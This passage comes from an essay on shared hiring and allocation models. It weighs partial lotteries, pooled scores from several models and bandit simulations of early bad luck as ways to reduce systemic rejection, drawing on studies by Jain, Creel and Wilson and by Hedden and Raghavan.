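| 11–20 | 10 | 5 |
| 21–30 | 0 | 5 |
| 31–100 | 0 | 0 |

The number of people rejected everywhere falls from 80 to 70. Most of this gain is possible even if only some firms take part. If one firm holds a lottery, the number falls to 75 on average, and if three do, it falls to about 71. But a lottery near the cutoff doesn't help a good applicant whom the model ranks 60th. To reach that person, a firm would have to extend the lottery much further down the list and interview many more weak applicants.

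The lottery lowers the quality of a firm's interviewees more when applicant quality falls quickly around the cutoff. If 60% of the applicants ranked 11–20 would do the job well and 55% of those ranked 21–30 would, the lottery lowers the share of good candidates among the 20 people a firm interviews by 1.25 percentage points. If the figures were 80% and 40%, the share would fall by 10 points.

In Jain, Creel and Wilson's simulations, a partial lottery usually lowered the quality of those selected only slightly. With places for a quarter of applicants and claims whose strength followed a bell curve, it lowered expected quality by 2% and reduced systemic rejection by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. The researchers also used Swiss data from 2003 to choose which unemployed people should get help finding work, aiming to pick those who would otherwise stay unemployed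 for at least a year. Of the quarter that the models ranked highest, 63.3% stayed unemployed that long, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. Giving out half of the places by lottery near the cutoff lowered the 63.3% by only 0.8 percentage points.

The loss was small partly because the predictions weren't very good. More than a third of the people the models picked would have found work within a year anyway, so replacing some of them with people just below the cutoff made little difference. A lottery causes a larger loss when the model accurately ranks candidates with similar scores.

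A lottery can also be limited to people about whom models disagree. Jain, Creel and Wilson trained 11 models, each on half the training data. They gave a place to everyone whom all 11 models put in the top quarter. They filled the remaining places by lottery from the people whom only some models put there, with better odds for those picked by more models. With one type of model, this lottery filled 32% of the places with a loss of 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for a lottery of the same size near the cutoff.

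In the hospital test, random selection often spread places more widely than switching between equally good models. *Allocation Multiplicity* reports that a lottery for a quarter of the places lowered the share of qualified patients by about 1 percentage point, and by at most 2 in the main results. When half of all patients could have a place, two draws of the lottery gave the same result for 89% of patients, compared with 94% to 99% for two models.

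Hedden and Raghavan's objection from merit still applies, since an applicant ranked 15th can fairly complain about losing an interview to someone ranked 28th. The complaint is much weaker when ten firms hold separate lotteries, because that applicant still gets about five interviews. It is strongest when only one employer is hiring, but then a lottery can't reduce rejection across employers.

People may also dislike losing something important for no reason. Creel and Hellman reply that a firm can have a good reason for holding a lottery even though there is no reason a particular person lost. They add that if the firm draws a model at random instead of a name, each successful applicant will still have been chosen by a good model. This may not persuade the people affected, but some medical schools have already admitted students by lottery, and lotteries have also been used to allocate Covid-19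 treatments. Jain, Creel and Wilson would not use lotteries in criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant's case separately and isn't dividing up a scarce good.

Unlike separate models, a lottery adds no information about applicants. It spreads the shared model's mistakes over more people without correcting any of them.

### One score from many models

A pooled score does add information because it combines the judgements of many models, though every firm still uses the same score. Hedden and Raghavan take this remedy most seriously. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each model's estimate was the candidate's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms hired one person each in random order. In the other, each firm had ten jobs, candidates preferred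 some firms to others, and the market reached a stable matching.

Hedden and Raghavan compared firms that all used one ordinary model, firms with separate models, and firms that all used the average of the separate models' scores. The pooled score led to the best hires for every number of firms they tried. Separate models did almost as well, and the single ordinary model did worse than both.

The pooled score performs best because every hiring decision uses all the evidence. With ten firms, the average of ten independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.16. Firms with separate models have just as much evidence between them, but each firm uses only its own part.

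The same advantage appears at the screening stage. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified, and nine models each judge 80% of both qualified and unqualified applicants correctly, with independent errors. A majority vote among the nine is a simple kind of pooled score:

| How nine firms screen | Qualified applicants whom all nine reject | Unqualified applicants who pass at least one |
|---|---|---|
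| One shared model | 20% | 20% |
| Nine separate models | almost none | 87% |
| One shared majority vote | 2% | 2% |

With the majority vote, half of all applicants still fail everywhere, as with one shared model, but very few of them are qualified. This should largely satisfy someone who objects to systemic rejection because it shuts out good applicants, but not someone who thinks every applicant deserves a human reader somewhere.

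These results assume that the models' errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.65, about what Kim and colleagues measured for language models rating résumés, averaging ten scores would reduce the error in the simulation from 0.5 to 0.41, compared with 0.16 if the errors were independent. Adding more models would hardly help, because averaging doesn't remove the error they all share. In the hospital data, *Allocation Multiplicity* found that all the equally good models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, so an average of those models would do the same. The pooled score also selected older patients than a random selection with as many qualified patients would.

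Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that pooling may also be impractical. If one vendor uses a personality test and another reads applicants' social media, a pooled score needs both, and the second source may not add enough to justify its cost. Including hiring managers' opinions would mean asking managers at every firm about every applicant, which defeats the purpose of using a model. Rival vendors would also have to share their scores, and a firm that paid for a better assessment would be sharing the benefit with its competitors.

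Pooling scores from several language models that read the same résumé would be cheap, but their errors are strongly correlated, which limits the benefit. Combining a test, a work sample and an interview would probably help more because their errors are likely to be more independent, but running all three would usually cost more.

Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to make up for some of this, but competition gives firms a reason to look for new evidence, not to share it.

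### Early bad luck in a shared record

Hedden and Raghavan consider another objection to shared models, which they think may be the strongest. Suppose the first few recruiters who see a candidate on a hiring platform happen to scroll past. The platform treats this as a sign of low quality and stops showing the candidate, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If recruiters relied on separate sources, one of them might still give the candidate a try.

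They study this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model from computer science. People arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. Everyone starts with the same few trial results for each option and picks the one with the better average so far, never trying the other just to learn about it. The record of results is either shared, so each person sees all earlier results, or separate, so each person sees only those from their own group.

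According to the theorem, after enough rounds, someone who looks at all the results is more likely to misjudge which option is better if the groups shared one record than if they kept separate ones. Each group eventually settles on one option for good. Suppose that, after a given set of trial results, a group has a 20% chance of settling on the worse option. With one shared record, the better option then stays undiscovered 20% of the time. With three separate records, if even one group settles on the better option, its results eventually show that it is better. It therefore stays undiscovered only if all three groups settle on the worse option, and the probability of that is 0.8% (0.2^3).

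The theorem concerns what an outsider could learn from all the records. A group that has settled on the worse option keeps choosing it, and learns what the others know only if somebody shares the results.

Separate records also fail if they all begin with the same misleading evidence. Suppose every group starts with one trial of each option, in which the better option failed and the worse one succeeded. The better option's average is then 0, and the worse option's average always stays above 0, so no group tries the better option again, however many groups there are. Vendors that train on the same historical data could have a similar problem with applicants whom past employers rarely hired.

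Hiring differs from this setting because two firms can't hire the same person. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran a second simulation with 100 candidates, 200 rounds of hiring and various numbers of firms. In each round, the firms took turns hiring the candidate who looked best among those left, and afterwards every firm saw how all the hires had performed. Firms with a shared model started with the same five observations of each candidate, while firms with separate models each started with their own five.

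Separate models led to better hires than the shared model and left fewer mistakes about who the best candidates were. But the ten separate firms started with 50 observations of each candidate between them, while the shared model started with five, so some of their advantage came from the extra evidence. The pooled version, which started with all 50 observations in one shared record, is a fairer comparison. It produced clearly better hires than separate models and about as many mistakes about who was best. In this simulation, keeping the firms' information separate had no advantage in itself.

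Hedden and Raghavan give other reasons to worry less. Large platforms such as LinkedIn already show some lower-ranked results to learn about them. Users with different tastes also try different things, and even a small share of risk-takers can produce enough evidence for everyone. A shared model could also be designed to explore, by giving a bonus to candidates whose estimates are uncertain. They cite research by Li, Raymond and Bergman using a Fortune 500 company's hiring data, in which such a model selected a more diverse group than models that picked the candidates with the highest estimates.

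However, because each person can hold only one job, firms must move down the list, but only until they fill their vacancies. Pymetrics' clients, for example, could fill every post from the many recommended applicants without learning anything about the people below the cutoff. If the model was wrong about those people, the hiring records would not show it. A lottery that let a few of them through would provide evidence of whether the model was wrong, a benefit that the estimates of lotteries' downsides leave out.
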